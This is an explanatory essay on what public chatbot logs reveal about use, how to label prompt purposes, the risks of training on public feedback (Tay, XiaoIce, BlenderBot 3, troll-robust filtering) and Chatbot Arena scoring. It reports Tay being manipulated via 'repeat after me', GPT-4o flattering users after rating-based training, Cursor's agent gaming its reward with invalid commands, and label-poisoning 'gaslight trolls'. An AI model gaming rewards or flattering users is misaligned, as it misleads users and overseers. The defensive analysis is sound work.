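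Estimates of play depend especially on how it is defined. In the ChatGPT study, games and role-play make up 0.4% of messages. But FlowingData's *What people use ChatGPT for* describes another classification in the same study, in which 11% of messages were "expressing", a group that includes personal reflection, exploration and play. Play could therefore make up anywhere from under 1% to several percent of messages, depending on how much of the "expressing" group one counts.

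The share of use devoted to coding also differs between commercial products. In September 2025, Anthropic put coding at 36% of its Claude sample, more than eight times the figure in the ChatGPT study. WildChat's 14.5% falls between them. Whether playgrounds exaggerate the demand for programming therefore depends on which users they are supposed to represent. A company that makes coding tools might find that WildChat understates the demand among its own users.

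The companies also decide what to publish. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent reports by OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content, although it is easy to find in WildChat. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' figures. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which combined seven existing datasets containing 24,521 conversations, shared with consent by about 5,000 people. According to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), the project found that a filter Anthropic uses to select work-related conversations would remove 48% of this material, especially personal and sensitive uses. The Observatory's sample is small and comes from volunteers, so it is more useful for showing what a filter removes than for replacing the companies'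 totals.

### Why the public logs differ

One obvious reason these logs differ from ordinary chatbot use is who visited the sites. Zheng and colleagues say that most of their visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. WildChat was on Hugging Face, a site for people who build AI systems, so most people looking for a recipe would never have come across it. English is also more common in these logs. Google found that only about a third of the queries in its worldwide usage data were in English, compared with 46% of WildChat and 78% of LMSYS-Chat-1M.

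Free access attracted people who wanted a large amount of text without paying for it. This must explain most of the templates, since a person who needs 20,000 job advertisements checked will look for a free model. It might also explain some of the fiction, because OpenAI was charging ordinary ChatGPT users for its best model during most of WildChat's first year. These people had real needs, but requests to process a database are a poor guide to what people want when they type their own messages to a chatbot.

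Anonymity probably increased the number of sexual requests, because neither site tied conversations to a named account. The increase can't be measured from the logs, because the companies don't publish comparable figures and the open version of WildChat-4.8M leaves out most of the relevant conversations. But both sites warned visitors that their words could become public, which should have discouraged some people from making such requests.

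Testing is harder to count because it looks like curiosity. Someone who asks a chatbot how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry" already knows the answer and wants to see whether the model gets it right. A topic classifier will label that question as language and a river-crossing riddle as logic, so the labels won't show that both are tests. If many people send the same riddle to several models and leave as soon as they get an answer, an analyst can be fairly confident that they were testing. A new riddle sent once is much harder to recognise as a test.

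The same mistreatment study found that adversarial and explicit prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M tended to come early in a conversation. This complicates the case for looking at each visitor's first command, since people may be most likely to test limits at the start. With enough data, it would be best to report first and later prompts separately.

What people ask for also changes over time. In Rijo's headline figures, writing fell from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests in just over two years. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia requests had reached 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. Visitors to the LMSYS site in 2023 were using text-only models and had little reason to ask for pictures. Comparing that log with ordinary use in 2026 would mix a change in technology with a difference between audiences.

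### Software agents and their interfaces

A software agent carries out a task itself, for example by clicking through a website or editing files. How people reach an agent or chatbot affects what they ask of it. At the start of Hicke and Tomlinson's study period, 5.3% of Bing Copilot conversations were attempts to go to a website. Someone would type "facebook", presumably because the chatbot was part of a search engine, where people were used to typing that. WildChat users almost never did this. They must have visited Facebook too, but nothing about a chatbot on Hugging Face suggested using it to get there.

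Anthropic's June 2026 report shows a larger effect. It compared Claude's chat and Cowork products with Claude Code, an agent that can work on programmers' files unattended. For blog posts and articles, the median conversation in chat and Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. Anthropic also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task, and the rest from their asking for different things.

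Claude Code runs on Anthropic's strongest models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when both products used the same model, Sonnet. People chose which product to use, though, and those who choose a programming agent may like delegating. Still, an analyst who counted messages would conclude that chat users cared 13 times as much about blog posts.

Four arenas that opened to the public by 2025 collected requests for software agents and similar tools:

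- Search Arena let visitors compare two chatbots that could search the web.
- Copilot Arena worked inside a code editor, where it offered programmers two ways to continue their code.
- Computer Agent Arena gave visitors a computer in the cloud and had agents operate it.
- BrowserArena sent agents to live websites to carry out tasks that users had submitted.

Search Arena released more than 24,000 conversations and classed only about a fifth of the requests as simple factual lookups. The share was higher in Bing Copilot, where lookups fell from 62% to 49% of conversations over the study period. The categories don't match exactly, but visitors to an arena may well save their harder questions for it, since someone who wants to know when a pharmacy closes has no reason to compare two answers and vote.

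Copilot Arena avoided this problem better than the others because programmers used it during their own work. Their unfinished code served as the prompt, so they didn't have to invent a task or even type a request. The resulting data on what code people want next is realistic, but researchers can learn little from it about why people were writing the program. The sample also includes only people willing to let researchers handle their code.

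The agent arenas are much less suited to errands. To cancel a gym membership or book a table, an agent would need the visitor's account, and few people would type a password into a stranger's experimental website. When two agents are compared, both would attempt the errand, so the visitor could end up with two reservations. A sensible visitor will instead ask for something harmless and repeatable, such as finding the cheapest flight without buying it. These arenas can therefore compare how well agents find information, but a lack of requests to pay bills doesn't mean that people would rather pay them themselves.

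An operator could avoid some of this by giving each visitor a practice account with a fictional inbox, calendar and bank balance. Visitors could then ask the agent to reschedule a dentist's appointment or dispute a charge without risking anything. The log would record which errands people think of when an account is available, but not which ones they would trust an agent to do with their own money. Asking visitors about that at the end would provide only weak evidence.

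### Asking Grok in public

On the social network X, users can mention the account of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and it replies publicly. *@GrokSet* (2026) contains 1,098,394 posts from 182,707 public threads with Grok from March to early October 2025. Threads average about six posts, often from several people.

Many requests to Grok are some version of "is this true?" under another person's post. Some users may simply want to find out. Others may be in an argument, already sure that the other person is wrong, and want a reply that confirms it in front of spectators. Still others may hope for a reply that makes Grok or its owner look bad. For the last two groups, even an accurate answer would be almost useless in private, because the audience is part of what they want and not just a distortion of their requests.

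These requests are partly demand for fact-checking. People do want disputes settled quickly, and spectators may learn something from the answers. But a builder who counted every request this way would overestimate how often people want their own beliefs checked. The builder could distinguish those users from people seeking support in an argument by looking at whose post the user asks about and what happens after the answer. Someone who asks about an opponent's claim, and then argues with Grok when it supports the opponent, was probably looking for an ally.

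The way the researchers collected the threads limits what an analyst can do with them. They started from Grok's activity and kept only threads with at least two turns, so requests Grok didn't answer are probably missing. They also removed web addresses from the text, which helps protect privacy but makes a question like "is this true?" impossible to interpret when it refers to a linked article.

ShareChat also includes about 13,000 Grok conversations in its language-filtered release. Those users decided to publish their conversations after having them, while people on X had to ask in public before seeing Grok's answer. Comparing similar questions from both collections could show how an audience changes the way people word them, though neither is a sample of Grok's private use.

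### Labeling prompts by purpose

Topic labels can't separate these motives. In Hicke and Tomlinson's scheme, a joke about history counts as history, and "small talk" is only for conversations without any other topic. Their closest label for play is "open-ended discovery", which covers people who are bored, curious or joking, but also people exploring a broad idea seriously. An operator who wants to know why people came needs a separate label for purpose:

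| Purpose | What the user wants | Example | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | To use the result outside the conversation | "Write to my landlord about the boiler" | A test, if the letter is invented |
| Test | To find out what the system can do | A riddle the user has already solved | A need, if it is homework |
| Play | To enjoy the exchange | "Review this kettle as a pirate" | A need, if the user writes comedy |
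| Attack | To cause harm or make the system break its rules | A disguised request for someone's address | A test by a safety researcher |

These labels should apply to prompts rather than people, and they shouldn't depend on whether the subject is unpleasant. Zheng and colleagues counted any conversation with a flagged user message as a jailbreak attempt (an attempt to get around a model's safeguards). That rule is convenient for a safety benchmark, but it treats openly asking a permissive model for an erotic story as an attack, when "play" would usually be the better label.

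Two people should independently label the purpose of each conversation in a random sample. They should see the whole conversation and be able to choose more than one purpose or "can't tell". Knowing whether the same user had sent the prompt to other models also helps. The operator can also ask a small share of visitors at the end whether they needed the answer, were testing the system or were having fun. Attackers will often lie about this, but most other people have no reason to.

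A language model can then label the rest, as long as the operator measures how often it is wrong. Researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two labelers would reach by chance:

**kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Hicke and Tomlinson took most of their labeling instructions from an earlier study, in which GPT-4 and a consensus of human labelers reached a kappa of 0.70 on topic but only 0.57 on intent. Purpose would probably be even harder to label, because it depends more on what the user was thinking.

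People also disagree about whether a chatbot has completed a user's task. Hicke and Tomlinson each judged a sample of WildChat conversations and agreed 62% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 49% agreement, so kappa was only (0.62 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49) = 0.25. Most of the disagreements were over conversations without a concrete task, such as one where the user typed only "Hi", which one of them tended to count as completed and the other didn't. Better software won't fix this kind of disagreement, so the operator has to decide how to count such conversations and write the rule down.

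Labels on private conversations are also hard to check, because researchers often can't read the conversations. Thoughtful Technologist's blog post *How People Use ChatGPT* points out that the big ChatGPT study validated its labels on just 149 conversations from WildChat, and that the human annotators often disagreed. Those conversations came from an unusual group of users, so a model could perform quite differently at labeling ordinary ones.

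Models can also refuse to label harmful prompts. Zheng and colleagues tested several models on 110 messages, most of them toxic ones that OpenAI's filter had missed. GPT-4 scored 0.71 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.00 because it refused to classify nearly every message. An operator should count refusals separately, since treating them as "not an attack" would hide the worst prompts.

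Even a fairly accurate labeler can greatly exaggerate a rare purpose. Suppose 5% of prompts are attacks, and a model catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of everything else. It will flag 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75% of prompts, and more than half of those will be innocent. If the operator knows both error rates from the hand-labeled sample, this formula recovers the true share:

**true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)**

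Here that is (0.0875 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05, or 5%. The correction works for the total but can't show which prompts were flagged by mistake, so it isn't a sound basis for deciding whom to ban. It also requires recent error rates from the same site, because a model that can spot attacks on a chatbot in 2023 may miss visitors trying to make a robot arm knock over a camera.

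## Training a system on what the public says to it

Some builders use a playground's log to train the system as well as to study its users. A troll can then change how the system treats everyone else, which is worse than skewing the analysis. The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took down about 16 hours later because it was posting racist abuse. Tay shows what can go wrong when a bot speaks in public, but the evidence that its users retrained it is weaker than is usually claimed.

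### Tay's day on Twitter

Microsoft built the chatbot Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, and tested it before release. The company's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), describes filters, stress tests and user studies with varied groups of people. Microsoft expected Tay to improve as more people talked to it. According to Fortune (2016), the company said at launch that it had trained Tay on anonymised public data and would record conversations to tailor Tay's replies to particular people.

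Within hours, someone on the anonymous forum 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages (O'Reilly, *Chatbots Breaking Bad*). Users found that Tay would post whatever they typed after "repeat after me", which Walker (2016) calls "a poorly conceived piece of programming". Microsoft began deleting the worst posts. Some of Tay's later replies were almost identical, so a Washington Post journalist suspected that staff had started editing them. Tay then signed off with a message about needing sleep. The Hustle's *Why, though?* puts the total at more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute, far too many for staff to read before they appeared.

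A bot can repeat a user's slur for several reasons. It may copy the words because the user asked it to, which leaves the bot unchanged for the next user. It may adapt to one person over a conversation, as Microsoft had said Tay would. The last reason, and the only one that involves training on the public, is that the builder's software may add the user's words to the data that shapes all future replies, so that people who never asked for abuse start to receive it.

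Microsoft's statements don't settle how much of this happened. The company first explained, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Snopes, 2016). A spokesperson then told eWeek that users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). In its apology, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability it didn't name.

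Outsiders have given conflicting explanations for Tay's offensive replies. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* argues that learning had little to do with them, and that Microsoft had used rules from ALICE, an older open-source chatbot, and forgotten to remove the one that made Tay repeat things. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, attributes them to users who skewed Tay's training data until it generated abuse of its own. The AI Incident Database notes that nobody outside Microsoft knows whether the repetition was a built-in feature or something Tay had learned, and that some of the offensive replies didn't involve repetition.

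It is therefore well established that Tay repeated text on request, and this explains many of its worst posts. Learning from users could plausibly explain some of the others, but a model trained on public text could also have produced them without learning anything that day. Microsoft could have settled the question by giving the same harmless prompts to two saved copies of Tay, one from the morning and one from the evening. If it ran this test, it hasn't published the results.

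### XiaoIce and its filters

Microsoft had some reason to be confident about Tay, because XiaoIce, a chatbot it had launched in China in 2014, had about 40 million users by then and had caused no comparable scandal. Santa Clara University published a comparison of the two bots that suggests their different online environments as a possible reason for the different outcomes. XiaoIce's design probably mattered too.

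*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that by May 2018 XiaoIce had collected more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies from its own conversations with the public, and that 70% of its replies came from these pairs. Before adding a pair to the database, software checked whether the reply suited XiaoIce's personality and removed personal information, inappropriate content and spelling mistakes. If a user typed something improper, or the system found no suitable reply, XiaoIce used a line that a person had written in advance.

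This describes XiaoIce two years after Tay, so Microsoft may have added some of the filters because of Tay. The comparison suggests that a bot can draw heavily on what the public says if the builder checks that material first, but it can't show how much the checking contributed to XiaoIce's success.

Filtering also changes whose tastes the bot reflects. To design XiaoIce's personality for the messaging service WeChat, Microsoft labeled millions of people as "desired" users or not, depending on whether they swore, bullied or made inappropriate requests. Most of the desired users were young women, so Microsoft gave XiaoIce the persona of an 18-year-old girl. The filter may well have kept conversations pleasant, but it also excluded the preferences of people who swear good-naturedly among friends.

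### Players in a fantasy game

The best evidence that public conversation is worth training on comes from LIGHT, Shuster and colleagues' fantasy role-playing game. Each player received a character and a location, then exchanged six lines with a model-controlled character. The model could only choose from replies that the researchers had checked for offensive language, so players could not make it repeat an insult by typing one. Another model awarded stars for how well each of the player's lines fitted the scene, and the stars counted towards a leaderboard.

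More than 13,000 people played, and the researchers trained new models on 41,131 of their conversations. They used only the players' lines as examples of what to say. When they used the bot's lines instead, accuracy fell from 86% to 74%.

The models were scored on how often they could pick the real next line out of 20. With the same number of examples, a model trained on players' lines scored 83.6%, and one trained on paid workers' lines scored 80.6%. Using all the players' lines raised the score to 86.0%, and combining both sources raised it to 87.2%. The players were unpaid, and the advertisements that attracted them cost about a fifth as much per line as hiring workers. To reach 80.6%, the researchers would have had to spend more than eight times as much on workers' lines as on players' lines.

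This test favored the players' lines because it used lines from the game. Over three rounds of training, accuracy on players' conversations rose from 81.6% to 87.6%, while accuracy on paid workers' conversations rose only from 87.1% to 87.7%. Training on the players' lines mostly made the models better at talking with players, which is useful for a game but would be less useful to someone building a bot for other people.

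The players' vocabulary differed sharply from the paid workers'. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often and "smiles" almost 13 times as often, while the workers wrote more about farms and harvests, topics they could keep discussing because they were being paid.

Lines from players with more stars were more useful for training, but even the conversations with the fewest stars helped a little. Leaving them out lowered accuracy from 87.1% to 86.7%, and a stricter cut lowered it to 85.4%. A careless player usually still writes something a person might say in that scene, so a builder shouldn't treat carelessness like sabotage.

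### BlenderBot's visitors

Visitors to BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot, had to be adults in the United States and agree that Meta could release their conversations, though they could untick a box to keep one private. They could give any reply a thumbs up or down. If they disliked a reply, they could choose a reason, and the bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it should have said. Filters checked messages from both the visitor and the bot, and the bot changed the subject if a message looked unsafe. Shuster and colleagues explain that Meta trained new versions later in large batches, so a visitor couldn't change the live model.

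Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages. This definition is broad, since one flagged message is enough in any conversation with fewer than 20. They put the adversarial share at about 30%, although their detailed figures give 26% of conversations and 29% of users' messages.

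Crowdworkers then rated a sample of messages from both sides:

| | All conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' messages rated good | 66.3% | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Users' messages rated inappropriate | 10.3% | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Bot's messages rated good | 83.1% | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Bot's messages rated inappropriate | 1.1% | 0.6% | 2.4% |

Publicity seems to have made the crowd more hostile. The visitors Meta attracted with a small advertising campaign before the launch rarely set off the safety filter. After news stories and social media posts about the bot, many more visitors wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook, or Meta and its chief executive. A builder who tests a bot quietly can expect worse behaviour once journalists have written about it.

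Users gave a thumbs up or down to only about 4.5% of the bot's replies, and these ratings were only moderately informative. Crowdworkers rated 89.7% of the liked replies as good, compared with 82.5% of those that received no reaction, so a thumbs up added little. A thumbs down was more informative, but crowdworkers still thought 53% of the replies marked "nonsensical" were good. Some of these users may have been trolling, while others knew what they had meant and could see that the bot had misunderstood. Feedback from adversarial conversations was less reliable, but some of it was still honest.

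Xu and colleagues used these ratings to train a reward model, a program that predicts whether people would call a reply good. Trained on 94,428 thumbs from visitors, it was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% when trained on only 22,928 ratings from crowdworkers. Combining the two, after dropping visitors whose thumbs looked unreliable, raised accuracy to 89.2%. Crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers for the test, which favours their ratings. Even so, the visitors' thumbs added little once the researchers had a decent number of careful ratings.

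The researchers then compared several ways of training a small version of the bot on the log. The scores below are the reward model's estimates of how many replies were good.

| What they added to the training | Good replies |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the public | 83.3% |
| Everything users wrote, as examples to imitate | 79.0% |
| Everything the bot wrote, as examples to imitate | 84.2% |
| The bot's replies, with visitors' own thumbs | 85.1% |
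| The bot's replies, rated by a reward model trained on visitors' thumbs | 89.5% |
| The bot's replies, rated by a reward model trained on thumbs, paid ratings and safety data | 90.4% |

In the last three rows, the training made the bot more likely to produce the good replies and less likely to produce the bad ones. A reward model helped so much because it could rate every reply in the log, whereas visitors had rated fewer than one in twenty.

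Imitating users made BlenderBot worse, although imitating players had improved the characters in LIGHT. In that game, the player and the bot both play characters, so a good line from a player is also a good line for the bot. BlenderBot's visitors often tested or insulted it, and few people want a chatbot that does that to them. Before training on users' words, a builder should ask whether the bot ought to talk the way its users do.

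Those scores are somewhat circular, because the same kind of model both guided the training and scored the result. The final, full-size version, BlenderBot 3x, also got better ratings from people. In a sample of conversations without unsafe messages, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of its replies as good, compared with 85.3% for the original. Visitors to the public site gave a thumbs up to 3.5% of its replies and a thumbs down to 1.4%, compared with 2.1% and 1.6% for the original.

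This training improved the bot's conversation but not its safety. In the most hostile conversations, the small version gave safe replies 64.2% of the time before the training and 59.8% afterwards. When the researchers taught it to answer unsafe messages with one stock line about a sensitive subject, the figure rose to 99.4%, but the share of good replies fell to 39.7% because the bot also used the line in harmless conversations. They fixed this by varying the line to mention the topic and by training the bot not to use it when the conversation was safe. It then gave safe replies 99.6% of the time without losing quality. Training a robot to refuse dangerous commands should likewise include plenty of harmless ones that it ought to obey.

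A builder can also learn more by asking what went wrong. Shuster and colleagues describe an experiment with paid workers in which an earlier version of BlenderBot gave good replies 33.2% of the time. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone raised this to 37.8%. Training on workers' corrections to the step that had failed, such as a badly chosen web search, raised it to 42.0%, and using both kinds of feedback raised it to 47.0%. Public visitors will rarely write corrections, but picking a reason from a short menu takes only one more tap.

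### Finding trolls without knowing who they are

Meta had to decide whose feedback to trust without knowing which users were trolls. Ju and colleagues built a test called SafetyMix to compare ways of deciding. They took messages that paid workers had already labeled as safe or unsafe and assigned them to invented users, about ten messages each. Half of the users were helpers, whose labels were correct, and half were trolls. The task was to train a safety filter on about 200 of these messages and then test it on 1,000 correctly labeled ones.

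With helpers alone, the filter was wrong 4% of the time. When half of the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, the error rate rose to 31%.

The main methods for reducing the damage work like this:

1. Split the labeled messages into several parts.
2. Train a model on all the parts except one, and have it predict the labels in the part it hasn't seen. Repeat this for every part.
3. Compare the predictions with the labels that users gave.
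4. Remove the labels that look wrong, and train the final filter on the rest.

An example-based method judges each message separately and removes it if the model disagrees with its label. A user-based method counts how often the model disagrees with each person, and removes everything from people who exceed a limit. Ju and colleagues also tried removing the worst users entirely and then removing suspicious messages from everyone else. A gentler method gives each message a score:

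**score = w × agreement on this message + (1 − w) × average agreement on the user's other messages**

Agreement is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, and *w* sets how much the message itself counts. Suppose the model gives a label a probability of 0.4, *w* is 0.5, and the system removes messages that score below 0.5. If agreement on the user's other labels averages 0.9, the score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, and the system keeps the message. If it averages 0.2, the score is 0.3, and the system removes the message. A helper can therefore disagree with the model occasionally without having the message removed.

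The table shows how often the final filter was wrong:

| Method | No trolls | Trolls reverse most labels | Trolls label at random | Trolls mark everything safe | Trolls send only subtle abuse, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 8% | 20% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 38% |
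| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 28% |
| Use the gentler score | 4% | 15% | 9% | 17% | 30% |
| Remove every troll, using the true answers | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

Removing both suspicious users and suspicious messages usually worked best, though it also discarded many legitimate examples. Against trolls who reversed most of their labels, it caught 83% of the troll examples, but 46% of the examples it removed were legitimate.

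All the removal methods made things worse against what Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls", who sent only subtle abuse and marked it as safe. The training data contained no correctly labeled examples of such abuse, so nothing in it contradicted the trolls' labels. The threat is realistic because a group could do the same to a chatbot by giving a thumbs up to replies that are harmful in some way the builder hasn't thought of.

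Ju and colleagues also tried their approach on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. Again, they identified poor messages better when they considered the user's other messages than when they judged each one separately. But these users hadn't labeled anything, so the experiment shows that rude people tend to be rude more than once. It doesn't show that the method can catch dishonest ratings on a real site.

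A public playground would be harder in some ways. The invented trolls each sent about ten messages under one identity, whereas real ones can open new accounts, and many visitors leave after one or two commands. Trolls would usually make up less than half of the visitors, though, so removing helpers by mistake could do more harm than the trolls do. The researchers also knew the true label of every message, whereas a real visitor who disagrees with the model may be giving an honest opinion. Such scores are a sensible way to choose training data, but an analyst who wants to know what visitors asked for should use the full log.

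### What a small trusted sample can do

When most of the data comes from trolls, helpers can't outvote them, but *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) proves that such data can still be useful if the builder has a small sample known to be honest.

Suppose a builder asks visitors how fast a robot arm should move, and only 20% of the answers are honest. The honest ones cluster around 10 centimetres per second. Trolls supply the rest, in four equally large clusters around 0, 40, 70 and 100. Nobody can tell from the log alone which cluster holds the honest answers. But at most five clusters can each contain 20% of the answers, so the builder can narrow the question to five possible answers. If a few people the builder trusts say 9, 10 and 12, the builder can easily choose the cluster around 10.

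The theorem covers problems much more complicated than a single average. Roughly, when an unknown fraction of the data is honest and the rest could be anything, an algorithm can produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to what the honest data alone would have given. The length of the list depends on the honest fraction, not on the size of the log. The number of trusted examples needed to choose from the list grows with the logarithm of its length, so doubling the list adds only a fixed number of examples.

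The algorithm works because trolls can't move the answer far with data that looks much like the honest data. If they push hard enough to move it a long way, their data forms a separate cluster that the algorithm can set aside.

The guarantee weakens as honest data becomes scarcer. For averages, the possible error grows roughly with 1 ÷ √(honest fraction), so it doubles if the honest fraction falls from 20% to 5%. The proof also requires that the honest answers not be too spread out, and it covers only problems with a simple mathematical shape (convex ones), which excludes training a large language model. For a chatbot, the theorem gives a reason to collect a trusted sample but little guidance on using it. BlenderBot's results fit that advice, although most of the improvement there came from the trusted ratings and the public's thumbs ratings added a little.

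The trusted sample must also come from the people the system is meant to serve. If the builder's engineers supply it, the algorithm will select visitors who resemble them and may exclude honest families and pensioners along with the trolls.

### When honest feedback misleads

Training on user ratings can go wrong even without trolls. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward in training. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

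Nothing suggests that the people who gave these ratings were dishonest. Someone who shows a chatbot a business plan will often prefer to hear that it is brilliant, and will rate the reply long before finding out whether that is true. OpenAI's trial with a small share of users had gone well for much the same reason. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

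LIGHT had a milder version of this problem. Shuster and colleagues measured how often players chose to start another conversation, and the rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with a larger model than with a smaller one. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but paid testers found it repetitive or boring more than twice as often. Preferring the livelier model is reasonable in a game, but a builder who used the same measure for a bot that answers medical questions would be choosing entertainment over accuracy.

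XiaoIce's builders aimed for long conversations and reached an average of 23 exchanges per session. Zhou and colleagues knew that a bot can prolong a chat by saying it doesn't understand and asking what the user means. They averaged the measure over one to six months because they expected few people to come back to a bot like that. Averaging over months discourages dull replies but not dependence, since someone who talks to XiaoIce all night instead of seeing friends raises the average. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that users might become addicted, and say the system may make a person take a break.

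Builders can also look for feedback in what people type next, which requires no rating buttons. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tried this with WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Training on the content of users' complaints and corrections improved a model's answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. The value of the feedback also depended heavily on the quality of the user's first prompt. This makes sense, because a person who rephrases a vague request may be correcting the bot or may only now have worked out what to ask for.

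Researchers have shown that a few users can change what a model treats as fact by rating its answers.

By 2026 some companies were training agents almost continuously on live use. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described its approach that March in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. It trained its coding agent on users' sessions and could test and release a new version about every five hours. It rewarded the agent for signs that users were satisfied, such as whether they kept its edits.

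Cursor had been discarding sessions in which its agent issued an invalid command, such as a badly formed request to read a file. The agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, because a discarded session carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those sessions as failures. The agent also began asking users questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, and Cursor had to adjust the reward again.

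Cursor's experience shows that problems can arise without trolls, and that a builder should record whatever the training discards, just as an operator should record refused commands. It doesn't show that continuous training would be safe on a playground, because people using a code editor have work to finish and little reason to sabotage it.

### Safeguards, in order

The first safeguard is to wait, for example a week, before training on anything visitors type. The delay gives the builder time to notice if a forum has sent a crowd, and lets each user build up the history that trust scores need. In the meantime, the bot can still remember what a person said earlier in the same conversation, as long as it doesn't carry that into conversations with other people.

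The builder can then score users and decide which data to train on. Someone should read a random sample of both the data the scoring removed and the data it kept. If much of the removed data came from polite people who disagree with the model, the limit is too strict.

Before training, the builder needs a trusted test set that the public can't influence. It should include ordinary requests from the intended users, hostile requests, harmless requests that resemble hostile ones, and some that tempt the bot to flatter. It also has to be large. If the rate of harmful replies rises from 1% to 2%, a set of 200 prompts will typically produce two harmful replies before training and four after, a difference that could easily be chance. Detecting that change reliably would take about 2,300 prompts for each version of the bot, if the builder tests each version on different prompts.

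Training should happen offline, on a copy that visitors can't reach. If the copy passes the tests, the builder can give it to a small share of visitors and compare it with the old version. Visitors' ratings shouldn't overrule a tester who thinks something is wrong, as the GPT-4o update showed.

Finally, the builder must be able to undo what the system has learned from the public. This requires keeping every released version and a record of the data that went into it, so that the builder can restore an earlier version or retrain without a particular group's messages. A bot like XiaoIce, which reuses old conversations directly, also needs a way to delete the bad ones, because restoring an earlier model would leave them in the database. Test copies should run on accounts the public can't see. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing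 it on 30 March 2016, a week after its launch, and it began posting about drugs.

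## Ranking systems by public votes

The best-known public-vote ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, now a company called Arena, which uses a formula to turn visitors' votes into a score for each chatbot. These scores work well for telling a strong model from a weak one, but when two models are nearly equal, a few percent of bad votes or a small advantage in the rules can decide which ranks higher.

### From a question to a score

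In *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a visitor types any prompt. The site suggests none, so that people will ask about different things. Two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can keep talking to both, then votes for one or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, and it draws a new pair for the next round.

Chiang and colleagues asked for pairwise votes because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to apply a rating scale in the same way. Two people who like an answer equally might give it seven and nine out of ten, but both can say which of two answers they prefer.

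The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. On the scale that Arena borrowed from chess, it is:

**chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))**

Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins 64% of votes, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91%. A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most likely.

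The formula also predicts results for pairs of models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is 200 points ahead of C and should win 76% of their battles. This lets the site rank hundreds of models without comparing every pair.

The weakness is that one score has to represent a model's strength at everything. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a weaker model, Llama-2-70b-chat, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games but only 53% on film recommendations. If visitors asked only about these two topics, GPT-4 would win 62% of battles (a lead of about 85 rating points) when 20% of prompts were about games, and 88% (about 346 points) when 80% were. A model's score therefore depends partly on what visitors ask, even if the models don't change.

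Small leads also take many votes to establish. A model that wins 52% of its battles against another is only 14 points ahead. Using votes on that pair alone, a test at the usual 5% significance level would need about 4,900 votes to have an 80% chance of telling this lead from a tie. Votes on other pairs help, but a model with the 1,000 votes that Arena requires for a listing can easily be ranked a few places too high or too low.

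Arena now shows this uncertainty as a "rank spread", which is worth quoting alongside any Arena rank. A model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole range of likely scores lies above its own. Its worst is 1 plus the number of other models whose range reaches above the bottom of its own. Suppose three models score 1,500, 1,495 and 1,480, each give or take 8 points. The second could rank from first to third, because its range (1,487 to 1,503) overlaps both others.

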